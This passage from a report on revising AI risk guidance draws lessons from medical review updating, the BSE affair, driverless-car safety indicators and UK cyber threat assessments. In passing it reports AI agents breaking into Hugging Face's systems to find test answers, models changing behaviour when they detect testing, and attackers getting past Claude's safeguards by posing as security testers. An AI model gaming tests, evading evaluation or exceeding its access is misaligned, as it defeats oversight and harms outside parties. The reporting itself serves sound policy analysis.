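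Gilbert and colleagues argue more modestly that a pooled result in 1970, even if too weak to change the advice, should have led researchers to publish more studies quickly. No study of sleeping position appeared between 1970 and 1986, although several investigators were collecting the data during those years. A literature search in 1980 would therefore have found nothing new. Surveillance of publications works best when somebody also asks researchers what unpublished data they have.

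The result also depends on what the reviewer compares. Some of the studies recorded only whether a baby slept on its front or in some other position. When the team compared front sleeping with all other positions combined, the running total did not reach significance until 1986, after five studies. That choice alone would have delayed the signal by 16 years.

Frequent recomputing also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a treatment has no effect and the data arrive in five equal batches, a reviewer who applies the usual 5% test after each batch has about a 14% chance of seeing at least one "significant" result. Reviewers can demand stronger evidence each time, but they will then take longer to detect real changes.

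The number of reviews an institution flags as outdated depends heavily on the method it uses. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Identifying Out-of-Date Systematic Reviews* applied five methods to the same 80 reviews. The Ottawa method, which uses the signals from Shojania's survival study, marked 34 of them as out of date. A version of cumulative meta-analysis that looks for large jumps in the pooled result marked seven, and two of the other methods marked none.

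The sleep studies also show that people's response to guidance can distort later evidence about it. The pooled odds ratio for front versus back sleeping was 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones, though front sleeping had probably not become more dangerous. While front sleeping was the standard advice, the families who followed it tended to be at low risk for other reasons, such as income, which concealed part of the harm. After the advice changed, the families still using the front position tended to be at higher risk, which exaggerated the harm. Gilbert and colleagues call this a "healthy adopter" effect and warn that it could completely hide a smaller harm. They could not rule out other explanations, such as parents misreporting a position they had learned was dangerous.

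The same thing could happen with AI. If the most careful companies are the first to adopt a recommended safety practice, they will have fewer incidents than the rest even if the practice does nothing. A regulator who compared the two groups would conclude that the guidance was working.

Randomised trials avoid this problem, but Gilbert's team found none on sleeping position. Even in the 2022 review by Priyadarshi, Balachander and Sankar, *Effect of sleep position in term healthy newborns*, 43 of the 54 studies were observational. An institution that reconsiders its advice only when trials are available may wait indefinitely.

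### A limited search in place of a full review

Repeating a systematic review in full is expensive, and usually the answer stays the same. Two groups, at the research organisation RAND and at the University of Ottawa, therefore developed quicker ways to judge whether a review needs updating. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which commissions reviews of medical treatments, had them combine their methods into one surveillance system. Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues (2013), in *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews*, describe how it works:

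1. A reviewer reruns the original search, but only in five leading general medical journals and about five specialist ones. The search starts six months before the original one ended, to catch studies that appeared late.
2. The reviewer picks out the relevant studies and enters their results in a table.
3. The team sends experts a list of the review's conclusions and asks whether each is still valid and what new evidence bears on it. Some of the experts worked on the original review and others did not.
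4. The team checks for safety alerts from regulators in the US, the UK and Canada.
5. For each conclusion, the team looks for signals such as a large trial with the opposite result, evidence of serious harm, a better treatment, or a change in statistical significance.
6. Each conclusion gets one of four labels, from "still valid" to "out of date".
7. The team judges how urgently the whole review needs updating: low, medium or high priority. One outdated conclusion can be enough for high priority if patients could come to harm.

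The team labels a conclusion "still valid" only if the search found no new evidence or just confirming evidence, and every expert who replied agreed. A conclusion is "possibly out of date" if some new evidence might change it or a minority of the experts think so, and "probably out of date" if the evidence is substantial or a majority think so. The team reserves "out of date" for clear cases, such as when a drug's maker has withdrawn it.

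Checking whether such labels are right requires full updates even of reviews where the quick check found nothing wrong. Institutions rarely pay for that, but the US agency happened to commission full updates of nine reviews that RAND had checked in 2009, including two with low priority. Shekelle, Motala and colleagues (2014), in *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews*, matched 127 of the original 149 conclusions with their counterparts in the new versions and rated each match good, fair or poor.

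| Label in 2009 | Conclusions | Good match | Fair match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still valid | 85 | 83 | 1 | 1 |
| Possibly out of date | 27 | 11 | 16 | 0 |
| Probably out of date | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of date | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The quick check was most reliable when it rated a conclusion "still valid". Only one of those conclusions was badly wrong. It held that drugs and surgery relieve acid reflux equally well, whereas the full update favoured surgery, partly because of a study that appeared after the quick search had ended. Of the 27 conclusions rated "possibly out of date", the full update left 16 substantially unchanged.

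Seven of the nine reviews also kept the same priority rating after the full update, and neither of the two low-priority reviews had changed in substance. That is encouraging, but two reviews are very few. The same team also made both sets of judgements and knew its earlier answers when making the later ones. Even for the 85 "still valid" conclusions, one serious error is statistically compatible with a true error rate of about 6%, and the rate could be higher because the conclusions came from only nine documents.

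Ahmadzai and colleagues then ran the combined system on 24 reviews between June 2011 and November 2012. They gave 17 of them (71%) low priority, five medium and two high. They checked ten of the reviews again about six months after the first check. Eight of the 265 conclusions in those ten reviews changed label, seven of them only from up to date to "possibly out of date". The researchers concluded that yearly checks would be more efficient than the six-monthly ones they had planned.

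They also checked whether the age of a review or the number of new studies predicted its need for updating, since a computer could then do most of the assessment. Neither was a reliable predictor. A review of a heart procedure had 33 relevant new studies and got low priority, while one on preventing breast cancer had three and got medium. Many new studies are small and confirm what doctors already know, and one large trial can outweigh all of them. The system therefore needs people who understand the subject, but in the first round a median of only 35% of the experts replied.

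Yearly checks suit a field in which trials take years. Shekelle and colleagues reported that each surveillance check took about three months. If the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows by more than half during one check. *When and how to update systematic reviews* advises more frequent surveillance soon after a new treatment is introduced, when studies are appearing quickly, and most guidance on frontier models is at a similar stage.

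An AI version would also need different sources. Five leading journals carry much of the important evidence in medicine, but evidence about a new AI model tends to come from its developer or a testing institute long before a journal publishes it. The list of conclusions, each with a label, transfers most easily, but it only works if the original document states its conclusions clearly. Even in medicine, Ahmadzai's team sometimes had to search an entire review to find them.

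### Whether updates follow the evidence

Surveillance is useful only if it affects when somebody updates the review. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, checked this for Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews. Of 682 reviews from 2010, Cochrane's authors had updated 293 (43%) by June 2017.

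If authors respond to evidence, they should update a review sooner when a relevant new trial appears. For 15 of the updated reviews, such a trial had come out within a year of the original. The median time to the update was 25 months for these and 34 months for 156 others. This difference was of borderline statistical significance, and the researchers found no clear evidence that new trials speed up updates. With only 15 reviews in one group, they could easily have missed a real effect.

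More worryingly, they found that authors took a median of 48 months to update the eight reviews whose conclusions changed, compared with 33 months for reviews whose conclusions stayed the same. A longer wait leaves more time for conclusions to change, so this doesn't prove that authors neglected the reviews that most needed attention. Either way, readers of those eight reviews typically relied on the old conclusion for about four years.

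Authors are slow to update their reviews because months of work will probably confirm the last version. In the same data, eight of the 204 updates that included a pooled result for a main outcome changed the conclusion, or about one in 25. A quick check that identifies the likely exceptions would save most of the effort of updating, provided the institution acts on the results.

### Guidance revised part by part

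Some institutions publish living guidance, which they revise part by part as evidence arrives instead of in full editions. They can change a recommendation within weeks of a decisive trial, without waiting for the rest of the document. NICE revised its COVID-19 recommendations this way.

The work of keeping guidance current is easy to underestimate. Somebody has to keep searching even when there is nothing to find, and the experts who judge the results have to stay available for years, whereas a conventional committee can disband after publication. If six months of medical research changes eight of 265 labels, a weekly search on any one of those subjects will nearly always find nothing that changes its label. More frequent searches also bring more false alarms, and a committee that reverses its advice after one small study and then reverses it again will lose its readers' trust.

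Revisions also create work for users. A company that has built a procedure around a recommendation must notice each revision and decide whether to change the procedure. Two companies may cite the same guidance in good faith and follow different versions of it. If a committee revises parts of its guidance at different times, those parts can also contradict each other. For example, if it raises its estimate of a threat in March but doesn't revise the matching safeguards until September, the two will be inconsistent until then.

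For these reasons, it makes sense to treat only some parts of a document as living. Constant attention is worthwhile where a decision depends on a conclusion that new evidence could plausibly change. In the security advice discussed above, that would include the time allowed for repairs but not the advice to keep tested backups.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has adopted part of this model. Its first edition came out on 29 January 2025, followed by a Key Update on capabilities and risks in October, another on technical safeguards and risk management in November, and a full second edition in February 2026. The updates were narrower than the editions but kept the backing of the same countries and organisations. The report's *Second Key Update* (2025) explains that the government-nominated panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy,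 which probably makes it easier to publish quickly.

Each yearly edition takes most of a year to prepare, and the updates made up for that delay. According to the contributor list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), planning for the second edition ran from February to July 2025, so it began almost as soon as the first was published.

Bengio and colleagues describe how the October update changed some of the January findings much more than others. Besides the spread of reasoning models, two changes stood out. Leading models could now reproduce almost 30% of real software vulnerabilities with a working attack at the first attempt, up from under 10%. Some models could also recognise when researchers were testing them and change their behaviour, which weakens the tests on which much other guidance depends. But the balance between attackers and defenders in cyber security was still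 unclear, and the effects on the labour market as a whole were still limited. A reviewer using the RAND labels could have marked the changed findings "out of date" and the unchanged ones "still valid", so that a minister would know which pages to reread.

The formula in the previous section gives a rough idea of how much the October update helped. If findings about capabilities have a median life of one year, as assumed before, they would have been outdated for an average of 28% of the time between the two editions without an update. A complete correction in mid-October lowers that share to about 18%, and one exactly halfway between the editions would have lowered it to 16%. The November update did not lower it further because it covered a different subject. Each subject therefore got only one update between the editions, although two updates in a year can look like a check every four months.

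The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared on 3 February 2026. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) connects it with the AI Impact Summit that India hosted later that month. A summit provides an audience of ministers, but its date doesn't depend on when new evidence appears. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), last revised in June 2026, lists only the two Key Updates from 2025.

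By then a second body, the UN's scientific panel on AI, was preparing its own assessment. The UN had set up the 40-member panel in 2025 to report every year, as L'Express' *Rapport de l’ONU sur l’IA* describes. Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the panel, so agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than it may seem. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) relays the panel's warning that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act.

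The panel soon had to supplement its own report. Later in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find answers to their test. In September, less than three months after its first report, the panel presented a second one to the UN General Assembly, on AI agents and the loss of human control, with the breach as its main case. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Bengio as saying that the conditions researchers had long warned about had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The breach prompted the extra report, and if the panel had kept strictly to its yearly mandate, it would not have covered the breach until the summer of 2027.

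### Review duties in law

Legislators who write a technical threshold into law face the same problem, except that an outdated number remains binding. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a fixed number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. This measure of compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do.

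A compute threshold can become outdated in two directions. Bengio and colleagues report that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs, so a model can become more capable without moving closer to the threshold. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a model just below the threshold can do what once took eight times as much compute. Meanwhile, cheaper chips allow more developers to cross the threshold with models that are no longer among the most capable, and regulators spend their time on those models.

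The EU AI Act, as first adopted, lets the European Commission change the compute threshold above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which needs no new law but is open to objection by the European Parliament and the member states. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not. The Commission must also review the Act on a schedule, with more frequent reviews for the lists of banned and high-risk uses than for the law as a whole. However, the Act sets no date for changing the compute threshold. The Commission must change it when necessary, so someone there first has to notice that it no longer works.

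California's SB 53 sets a firm review schedule but gives the reviewer less power. Every year, a state department must review the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model, and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. If the department reports that a definition is outdated while the legislature is busy with other matters, the outdated definition will continue to apply.

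The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has planned a formal review of its voluntary risk-management framework, with input from users. NIST can revise the framework without legislative approval. But many organisations copy such frameworks into their own procedures, and those copies do not change when NIST revises the original.

All of these arrangements require somebody to decide that the old text is no longer good enough and then win agreement on a new one. The US blood lead reference value avoids much of that argument. Doctors and health departments use it to identify children with unusually high blood lead levels and look for the source. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a national health survey to set the value at the level that only a small, fixed percentage of young children exceed. When a later survey shows that children's levels have fallen,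 the same calculation gives a lower value. Officials still have to run the calculation and adopt the result, but they don't have to debate again what "high" should mean.

The method works because the reference value is meant only to identify the children with the most lead compared with others, not to mark a safe amount. If every child's exposure doubled, the value would double too. A legislature could similarly define frontier models as the few per cent with the most training compute each year, and the definition would adjust automatically as training compute grew. But it would cover the same share of models whether they were all harmless or all dangerous. A threshold that tracked danger would have to be recalculated from a measurement of danger, and nobody yet has a measurement for AI as dependable as a blood test is for lead.

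## Tracking the assumptions behind an assessment

In February 1989 a group of scientists led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood told the British government that mad cow disease was most unlikely to have any implications for human health. Vets had identified the disease, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), which slowly destroys a cow's brain, just over two years earlier. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef, and no ethical experiment could settle the question, so the group reasoned from the most similar disease it knew.

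That disease was scrapie, which affects sheep. Southwood's group thought that cattle had caught scrapie from feed containing the remains of infected sheep, and that BSE would therefore behave much like scrapie. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for more than two centuries without apparent harm, so the group reasoned that people who ate beef would probably be safe too. In the same report, they warned that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

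Lord Phillips, the judge who led the public inquiry into BSE, reported in 2000 that officials and ministers had cited Southwood's report as settled science, though it was a provisional opinion. He did not think they were lying, because they believed the risk was remote. But once they stopped repeating the warning, they had less reason to check whether BSE still looked like scrapie.

In May 1990 vets found a disease similar to BSE in a pet cat, and then in other cats. The case for the safety of beef depended on BSE behaving like scrapie, which cats do not naturally catch. The discovery suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie could not, though it did not prove that people could catch BSE. The government responded by assuring the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 it announced that BSE was the likely cause of a new, fatal brain disease in humans.

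A scheduled review or a literature search in 1990 would have found the case of the infected cat. To see why it mattered to advice about beef, the reviewer would also have needed a written record of what the advice assumed.

### From an assumption to a trigger

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed a method for tracking assumptions, called assumption-based planning, in their work for the US Army. Planners look for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change when it failed, and vulnerable if a plausible event during the plan's life would make it fail. For each such assumption, planners name signposts, which are observable events or measurements showing that it is weakening. They also prepare actions to keep the assumption true, and others to limit the damage if it fails.

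The British government took one such precaution in 1989, when it banned the cattle offal most likely to carry BSE from human food. This went further than Southwood's group had recommended. But slaughterhouses often removed the offal carelessly. Phillips found that the government had played down the ban's importance when presenting it, and people take less care with a precaution when they believe the danger is remote.

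US intelligence agencies use a similar exercise, the key assumptions check, to find unstated assumptions. Analysts write down their current conclusion and list every premise that must hold for it to be true. They then ask why each premise must hold and what would make it fail. The CIA's handbook illustrates this with the Washington sniper attacks of 2002, when police concentrated on a lone gunman in a white van, but the killers were two people in a dark blue saloon.

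An institution can combine the two methods in five steps:

1. Write down every assumption that the conclusion needs, including those that seem too obvious to mention.
2. Suppose that each one is false, and keep those whose failure would change the conclusion.
3. Name a signpost for each assumption on the shorter list.
4. Fix a trigger, meaning a value of the signpost at which a review must begin.
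5. Name the person who watches the signpost and the person who has to start the review.

For BSE, the assumption to track would have been that the disease behaves like scrapie. Natural infection in a species that doesn't catch scrapie would have been a good signpost, with one confirmed case as the trigger. The government carefully counted sick cattle, which measured the size of the epidemic but was little help in judging whether people could catch the disease.

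Requiring a review after a single case is strict, but Southwood's own warning justifies it, since a review is a small burden compared with the harm he described. The trigger only starts the review and does not determine its conclusion. Scientists who met in May 1990 could honestly have concluded that beef was still probably safe, but they would have had to find a better reason than the history of scrapie or admit that they no longer had one.

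Institutions have to fix the value in advance because people who have defended a conclusion in public can usually explain away one awkward finding. Officials would find it much harder to dismiss an infected cat as a curiosity if they had written a year earlier that such a cat would make them reconsider.

### Indicators for driverless cars

Makers of driverless cars face the same problem in a form that is easier to measure. A developer has to argue that a car is safe before it goes on the road, but the roads, the software and other drivers' behaviour change afterwards. The developer makes this argument in a safety case, which breaks the claim that the car is acceptably safe into smaller claims and supports the smallest with evidence. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to keep checking the argument against data from cars in use.

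Developers track the assumptions behind a safety case with safety performance indicators, each of which links a measurement and a threshold to one claim in the case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) analyses these indicators in detail. Suppose a developer claims that its cars detect pedestrians early enough to stop, and sets a threshold of at most one late detection per 10,000 pedestrians. If the fleet's records show two per 10,000, the claim has failed, and engineers must find out why and respond.

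A measurement past the threshold means that the claim is false, but the claim can also be false when the measurement is within the threshold. The cars might detect every pedestrian in time and still fail to stop because their brakes are worn. Likewise, an institution has only weak evidence that an assumption holds if the signpost for it hasn't been triggered.

The UL 4600 standard distinguishes between lagging indicators, which record harm that has already happened, and leading indicators, which are meant to change before harm occurs. A crash is a lagging indicator, while an unexpected activation of the car's emergency systems is a leading one. The standard doesn't accept a set of indicators that are all lagging. For BSE, the infected cats were a leading indicator, but the government changed its position on human health only after the human cases, which were a lagging one.

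Leading indicators are guesses about what comes before harm, and they may be poor. The standard therefore strongly recommends that developers check leading indicators against later data from the lagging ones and adjust the leading indicators accordingly. It also calls for a response in proportion to the danger. Ratiu and colleagues list options ranging from lowering the cars' speed, to keeping them out of certain areas, to taking the whole fleet off the road. An institution that relies on expert guidance could similarly tighten a rule during a review, so that people don't have to act on doubtful guidance in the meantime.

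Ratiu and colleagues also describe how such a system could fail. The world may be too complicated for any set of indicators to cover, a warning may come too late to use, and engineers may not find the cause in time. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If an accident happens and none of the indicators lower in the argument had moved, the set was incomplete, and the engineers should add to it. The same is true if an indicator for a broad claim crosses its threshold while those for the narrower claims beneath it do not.

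They present this as a starting point, and it depends on a stream of data that most guidance on AI risk doesn't have. A car maker owns the records of its fleet, but a ministry that relies on an assessment of cyber attacks has to learn about attacks from victims, who may not have noticed them, and from AI companies, which may not want to disclose them.

### Assumptions in models of AI risk

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe considered the same idea for AI. They struggled with how to validate a model of catastrophic risk, because the catastrophes it is supposed to predict haven't happened. They thought tracking the model's assumptions was more manageable. Modellers set values for inputs such as the frequency of attacks and the strength of defences when they build a model, and any of these values can later become inaccurate.

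Workshop participants proposed a register that records the assumptions behind each number in the model, the evidence for them and how confident the modellers are. When news arrives, whoever maintains the model can look up which entries it affects. The participants named several sources of such news, including threat intelligence, incident databases and AI companies' logs of how attackers use their models.

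Jackson and colleagues also discuss a test that would help institutions choose which assumptions to watch, although they recommend it as a check on the quality of a model. The modellers vary one input over its plausible range and see how far the final estimate moves. If it barely moves, an error in that input matters little, and nobody needs to watch it closely. If it moves a great deal, the estimate depends heavily on the assumption behind that input. Varying inputs one at a time can mislead, however, because AI abilities tend to improve together. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so two assumptions that look independent in the register may fail at about the same time.

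The experts did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they broadly agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt updates and that a fixed calendar alone was not enough. The paper gives four examples of what might prompt an update: the release of a significantly more capable AI model, a new kind of attack campaign, new capability test results, and the failure of a core assumption.

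In this report's terms, these are signposts and not yet triggers, because none has a value attached. Developers describe most new models as significantly more capable than the last, and institutes publish new test results all the time. A maintainer who reviewed the whole risk model each time would be reviewing it constantly, and one who waited for something obviously important would again be relying on judgement after the fact.

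### An attack with nobody in the loop

A judgement by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is specific enough to take through all five steps. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, the NCSC judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely to 2027" and added that skilled attackers would need to "remain in the loop".

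"Unlikely" has a fixed meaning in British government assessments. Analysts choose their words from an official probability yardstick:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The NCSC therefore put the chance of such attacks at roughly 30%. Many readers would take "unlikely" to mean a much smaller chance, and the assessment's next sentence encourages that reading because it contains no word of probability. It says that attacks will need a skilled person, which can't be certain if there is a 30% chance of attacks that don't. The original document had already weakened the hedge before any official quoted it.

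Other parts of the wording would make the judgement hard to score. "To 2027" could mean until the start or the end of that year. "Advanced" is not defined. The sentence is about the development of these attacks, so a reader could argue that a capability that exists only in a laboratory already counts.

The assessment does not list the assumptions behind this judgement. Some of the assumptions in the table below come from elsewhere in the assessment, and the rest are reconstructed from what must be true for the judgement to hold. The signposts and triggers are illustrative.

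| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot carry out every stage of an advanced attack unaided | Stages that models complete on a simulated network | One model finishes a whole attack |
| Attackers need skilled people to direct real operations | Human decisions per operation in incident reports | A confirmed intrusion in which people made only a few decisions |
| Only states with money, data and expertise can get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations | The kind of AI model that investigators find in real attacks | An advanced operation that relied on a commercial model |
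| Safeguards and restricted access keep attackers from using the most capable models freely | Reports of attackers who got past them | A large operation that ran on a leading model |

These triggers were chosen in December 2026 with the benefit of hindsight, but none required much foresight, because each describes the opposite of an assumption.

The signpost for the first assumption counts completed stages as well as completed attacks because stage counts show progress earlier. Suppose an attack has ten stages and a model completes each one with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the whole attack with probability p¹⁰, which is about 3% at p = 0.7, 11% at p = 0.8 and 35% at p = 0.9. Somebody who tracked only completed attacks would see almost nothing while p rose from 0.5 to 0.7, and then a sudden jump, even though the number of completed stages had been rising steadily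 throughout. Real stages are not independent and a model can often retry a failed one, so these figures are only a guide, but the pattern of slow progress followed by a jump should still hold.

### Real attacks and simulated networks

In November 2025, six months after the assessment, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a group working for the Chinese state. The attackers had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to search for weaknesses, break in, collect passwords and sort through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

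People still chose this campaign's targets and approved the most important steps, and somebody had to check Claude's results because it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. The NCSC's statement that skilled people would stay in the loop was still true, but they were making far fewer decisions. A reviewer using the table above would have found three triggers at once: few human decisions, a commercial model, and safeguards that the attackers got past by pretending to be security testers. Anthropic is the main source for all of this, and outsiders could check little of it, which is a good reason to review an assumption before abandoning it.

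In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on one of the institute's simulated company networks from beginning to end, although most of its attempts failed. By May, GPT-5.5 had done so too. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* says that AI agents are making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios.

The simulated network differed from a real target, however. AISI's testers gave the models a place to start, and no defenders responded, as in the later Zero Energy test, so the models weren't hindered by making noise that would have alerted a security team. The spring results are therefore strong evidence against the assumption that AI can't chain the stages of an attack together, but much weaker evidence against the forecast that real attackers would still need people in 2027. GPT-6 Astra's success on the tougher Zero Energy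 network in December is stronger evidence against that forecast, though still weaker than the evidence against the assumption.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to dismiss, because the company's systems were real and no human attacker was directing OpenAI's agents. On a literal reading, the event the NCSC called unlikely may already have happened. But the NCSC was writing about hostile states and criminals, and a company's test that went wrong is a different kind of event with different remedies. An institution could have avoided this dispute by agreeing beforehand on what would count as the event.

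O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports an NCSC notice of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Criminals took agent software that security testers use to probe their clients' networks and combined it with cheap open models, or with commercial ones accessed through illegal resellers. Their systems searched for weaknesses in internet-facing services and exploited them automatically, and some organisations lost services or suffered breaches. None of the weaknesses was new, and the attacks were automated but hardly advanced, so they don't refute the forecast either. But they weaken the idea that an attacker needs a state's resources to automate much of an intrusion.

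The forecast could still turn out right even though its reasoning has failed. A spy agency may keep a person in charge of an operation because it fears exposure, long after the AI could run it without help. Anyone who checks only whether the forecast came true would then conclude that the assessment was sound and keep trusting an outdated account of AI's limits. Those limits matter more than the forecast to a hospital deciding how fast to repair its systems.

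### Three assessments in under three years

Of the NCSC's three published assessments of AI and cyber attacks, the earliest was the most open about what could make it wrong. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, dated 24 January 2024, assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI over the next two years. It said that this assumption "should be kept under review" because a breakthrough could change the threat. It also said that more numerous, more complex and more damaging cyber operations would indicate that attackers had learned to use AI effectively.

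That is more than most guidance offers, but it falls short of a working system. The analysts didn't define a breakthrough, set a value for the signpost or name anyone to watch it. The signpost also changes only after attacks have happened, and attacks can increase for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a war.

The May 2025 assessment has no equivalent passage. It states instead that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a chance of 55–75%. This is candid, and may describe the field more fairly than an assumption of no breakthrough, but it gives readers nothing to watch for. A company that took it seriously would know that the assessment would probably need correcting, but not which part.

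The two documents also show which beliefs changed. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give attackers little or no help with lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network) over the next two years. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude was doing this for a state group within that period. The agency also expected in 2024 that good training data would remain crucial to using AI effectively in cyber operations up to 2025, although it saw a realistic possibility that such barriers would matter less over time. By 2025 it expected most groups to use or adapt commercial and open models. That forecast has held up well. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian attackers have been retraining open models instead of building new ones.

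The newest assessment, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers current trends and projections to 2028. It came out alongside the agency's annual review on 3 November 2026, nearly 18 months after the previous assessment. The gap between the first two was 15 months, so the interval grew while AI progress was speeding up. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency's chief executive warned in a speech between the last two assessments that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale across essential services. But readers of the 2025 assessment can't learn from a speech which of its judgements to stop using.

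Secondhand accounts of the new judgements already disagree. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reports that the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028. *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the trade association techUK, uses "likely" instead. On the yardstick, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "likely" means 55–75%. A board member and a colleague who read different accounts will come to a meeting with different estimates of the risk, and both will believe they are quoting the government.

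Much of what the NCSC told organisations in 2025 still stands. It expected AI to improve existing techniques rather than create new ones, and techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* notes that none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four familiar routes: internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services. The NCSC can count only the incidents it hears about, so a new method might go unnoticed for a while. Even so, the work companies did in 2025 to fix known weaknesses is still worthwhile.

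The same goes for the analysts' warning that critical systems might become more vulnerable if defences lagged behind. That condition looks easily met. POST, the UK Parliament's office for research on science and technology, reports that 28% of the public sector's computer systems were "risky legacy" technology in 2024.

The comparison clearly overturns the belief that an AI system can't carry out a complex attack from start to finish, and it weakens the belief that advanced use requires a state's resources. Within about a month of the new assessment, the NCSC also published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which says that progress in frontier AI changes the calculation of risk for all organisations. The projections to 2028 may well still hold, but their readers had reason to check them again before the end of the year.

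### Triggers or a calendar

The argument for reviewing guidance when a trigger fires, and not on fixed dates, needs four premises:

1. Assessments go out of date because particular assumptions fail, and not because of their age.
2. Somebody can name the important assumptions in advance.
3. A failing assumption leaves visible signs while there is still time to act.
4. Somebody is watching for the signs and has the authority to start a review.

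There is decent evidence, including Ahmadzai's team's findings on medical reviews, that age is a poor guide to whether guidance is outdated. The NCSC's 2025 assessment also aged unevenly: its account of attackers' familiar methods was still accurate after its account of AI's limits had become wrong. But guidance can also become outdated through many small changes, none large enough to set off a trigger. If attacks become a little cheaper, faster and harder to detect every few months, the total change may justify new advice before any single signpost reaches its trigger value.

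People can name some of their assumptions in advance. Southwood's group knew that it was reasoning from scrapie, and the NCSC's analysts wrote down their assumption about breakthroughs in 2024. Assumptions are harder to name when they are so widely shared that nobody notices them. Few analysts in early 2025 would have listed "an AI company's own tests will not break into other companies" as an assumption behind a national threat assessment. Analysts cannot set a signpost for this kind of surprise, because a signpost has to be tied to an assumption that somebody has already identified.

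This objection is correct, but it applies almost as much to reviews held on a fixed schedule. A committee that meets every year with the same blind spot will miss the same thing every year. The proposal by Ratiu and colleagues to monitor the indicators helps a little, but only after a surprise that no signpost caught, when the institution can learn that its list is incomplete.

Visible signs are the weakest part of the argument in cyber security, because a hostile state that has fully automated its attacks will try to hide it. Simulations avoid this problem by measuring what attackers could do, regardless of what they reveal. That is the best reason to use simulations as signposts, even though they are poor evidence of what is happening in real attacks.

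In practice, nobody may be tracking the assumptions. Jackson and colleagues point out that tracking depends on who can see the information and who has the mandate and money to act on it. AI companies hold the usage logs, victims know about the incidents, and intelligence agencies have secret reports that they can't share with most of the people who rely on their assessments. Workshop participants suggested that governments could help coordinate the reporting, and that some body should turn the reports into triggers for review. They wanted a trusted third party, neither government nor industry, to receive sensitive information, as NASA's confidential reporting system does for aviation safety. They also worried that risk modelling and AI testing have too few resources to keep up.

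A simple calculation brings these objections together. Suppose an institution reviews its guidance every T months, and that a failure is equally likely at any time between two reviews. On a calendar alone the average detection delay, meaning the time between guidance becoming outdated and the institution noticing, is T/2. Now add signposts that catch a share q of all failures and lead to a review d months later, while the rest wait for the calendar:

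average detection delay = q × d + (1 − q) × T/2

If reviews take place every 18 months, about the length of the NCSC's last interval, they will detect a failed assumption after an average of nine months. If signposts catch 60% of failures and a review follows within one month, the average delay falls to 0.6 + 3.6 = 4.2 months. Doubling the number of scheduled reviews instead would reduce it to 4.5 months. If nobody monitors the signposts, they catch no failures and the delay stays at nine months. The 60% is invented, and no institution that assesses AI risk has a long enough record to estimate its own figure.

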